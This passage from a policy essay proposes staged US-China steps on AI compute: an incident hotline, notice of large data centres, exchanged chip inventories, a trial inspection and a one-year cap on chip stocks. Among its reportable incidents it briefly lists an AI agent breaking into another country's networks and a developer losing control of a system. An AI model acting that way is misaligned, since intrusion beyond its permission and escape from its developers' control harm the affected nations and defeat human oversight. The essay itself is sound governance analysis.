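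The incident channel should stay separate from that bargain, because it has to work when relations are at their worst, which may well be just after chip talks have collapsed. But the two governments need not wait for the channel to build trust before discussing how to count chips. Bessent and He could start that discussion in the trade talks, where the two sides already make concessions on controls in exchange for minerals. The steps below begin with what the governments have agreed, and each requires more access than the last.

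### From notification to a temporary cap

**Notification.** The governments could begin by finishing the incident channel. They would need a short list of reportable incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks or a developer losing control of a system. Each side would also need a duty office, and both would need to agree on a reporting deadline, perhaps 24 hours. Separately, they could notify each other of any new data centre above 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s. Satellites would find such a site anyway, so the notice would reveal little, and each side could easily check the other's honesty.

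The clearest sign of failure would be a serious incident that one government learned about from the news, with nobody answering when it called the other. This worry is realistic because China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Monthly test calls would give an earlier warning without waiting for an incident, since an office that misses them is unlikely to answer in a crisis.

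**Exchanged inventories.** Each government would then give the other a confidential list of commercial data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The list would give each site's location and the number and type of its chips. The governments could leave military sites and smaller data centres for later, which would make the first exchange incomplete but much easier to accept. The exchange would also reveal less than the research sharing that Trump rejected, because a chip count doesn't show how a company trains its models.

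Smuggled chips would complicate the register. If a Chinese company declared 20,000 Nvidia chips that it had bought illegally, American investigators could use the list to find the sellers. Beijing would therefore have good reason to leave those chips out, which would make the register wrong from the start. To encourage disclosure, the first lists could omit serial numbers, and Washington could promise not to use them to investigate past sales. This would be an amnesty for smugglers, and many members of Congress would call it one.

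China would also reveal more than the United States, so Washington would have to offer something in return. More licences for Nvidia's H200 would be a poor offer, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips. A truce that lasted a year instead of two months might be worth more to both sides, and each could make renewal depend on an updated inventory.

A list that omits a site the other side already knows about would be a warning sign. If China left out Huawei's data centre at Horinger, for instance, Washington would ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a disagreement over which chips count. But if China refused to discuss the omission, the exchange would be failing, and inspectors would have no reliable list to check.

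The United States and the Soviet Union tried something like a trial inspection in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They wanted to compare methods for checking compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not ratified, which limited the size of nuclear tests. In 1990 they agreed on a verification protocol and the treaty entered into force.

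For chips, each government could offer five commercial data centres and let the other choose one. A random check of about 300 chips would be enough to test the host's list. The main purpose would be to learn how long a count takes, what the inspectors see by accident and whether a company can keep serving its customers during the visit. Washington would need a willing American company and might have to pay it.

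The trial would be failing if the host changed the site at the last minute, chose the racks itself or kept the team waiting long enough to move chips in. The visitors could also ruin it by bringing intelligence officers to map the cooling system. If the host found out, it would be right to stop the trial, and companies elsewhere would refuse to volunteer.

**A cap with an end date.** The governments would set a cap only after that, and the first one could last a year. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. If both stocks grew 2.5-fold that year, in line with recent growth in chip sales, they would reach 25 million and 2.5 million without a cap. Caps of 20 million and 2 million would hold each country 20% below those totals, enough to affect purchases without requiring either to remove chips.

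Beijing would object that these caps preserve a ratio of 10 to 1. If China's cap were 4 million instead, the ratio between the caps would fall to 5 to 1, but Washington would object because the agreement would then restrain only the United States, unless China obtained far more chips than expected. A one-year term makes either version easier to try because it limits the damage from a badly chosen initial cap and lets the disadvantaged side demand better terms at renewal or leave.

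The sign to watch would be the gap between the number of chips on each country's register and the number factories report delivering to it. A small gap is normal, but if it grew from one quarterly report to the next and visits didn't explain it, someone would probably be building an undeclared stock. A rush to build empty data centres before the end of the year would be a sign that companies or governments did not expect the cap to continue.

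If the channel took six months from January 2027, the inventories another year and the trial inspection six months more, the governments would not be ready to negotiate a cap until the end of 2028, weeks before Trump leaves office. The new Congress may also tighten chip controls from January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, says Beijing already expects trouble. The governments could save time by overlapping the steps, for example by inspecting one data centre on each side while the lists were still incomplete. They would then learn within months whether either side would actually admit inspectors.
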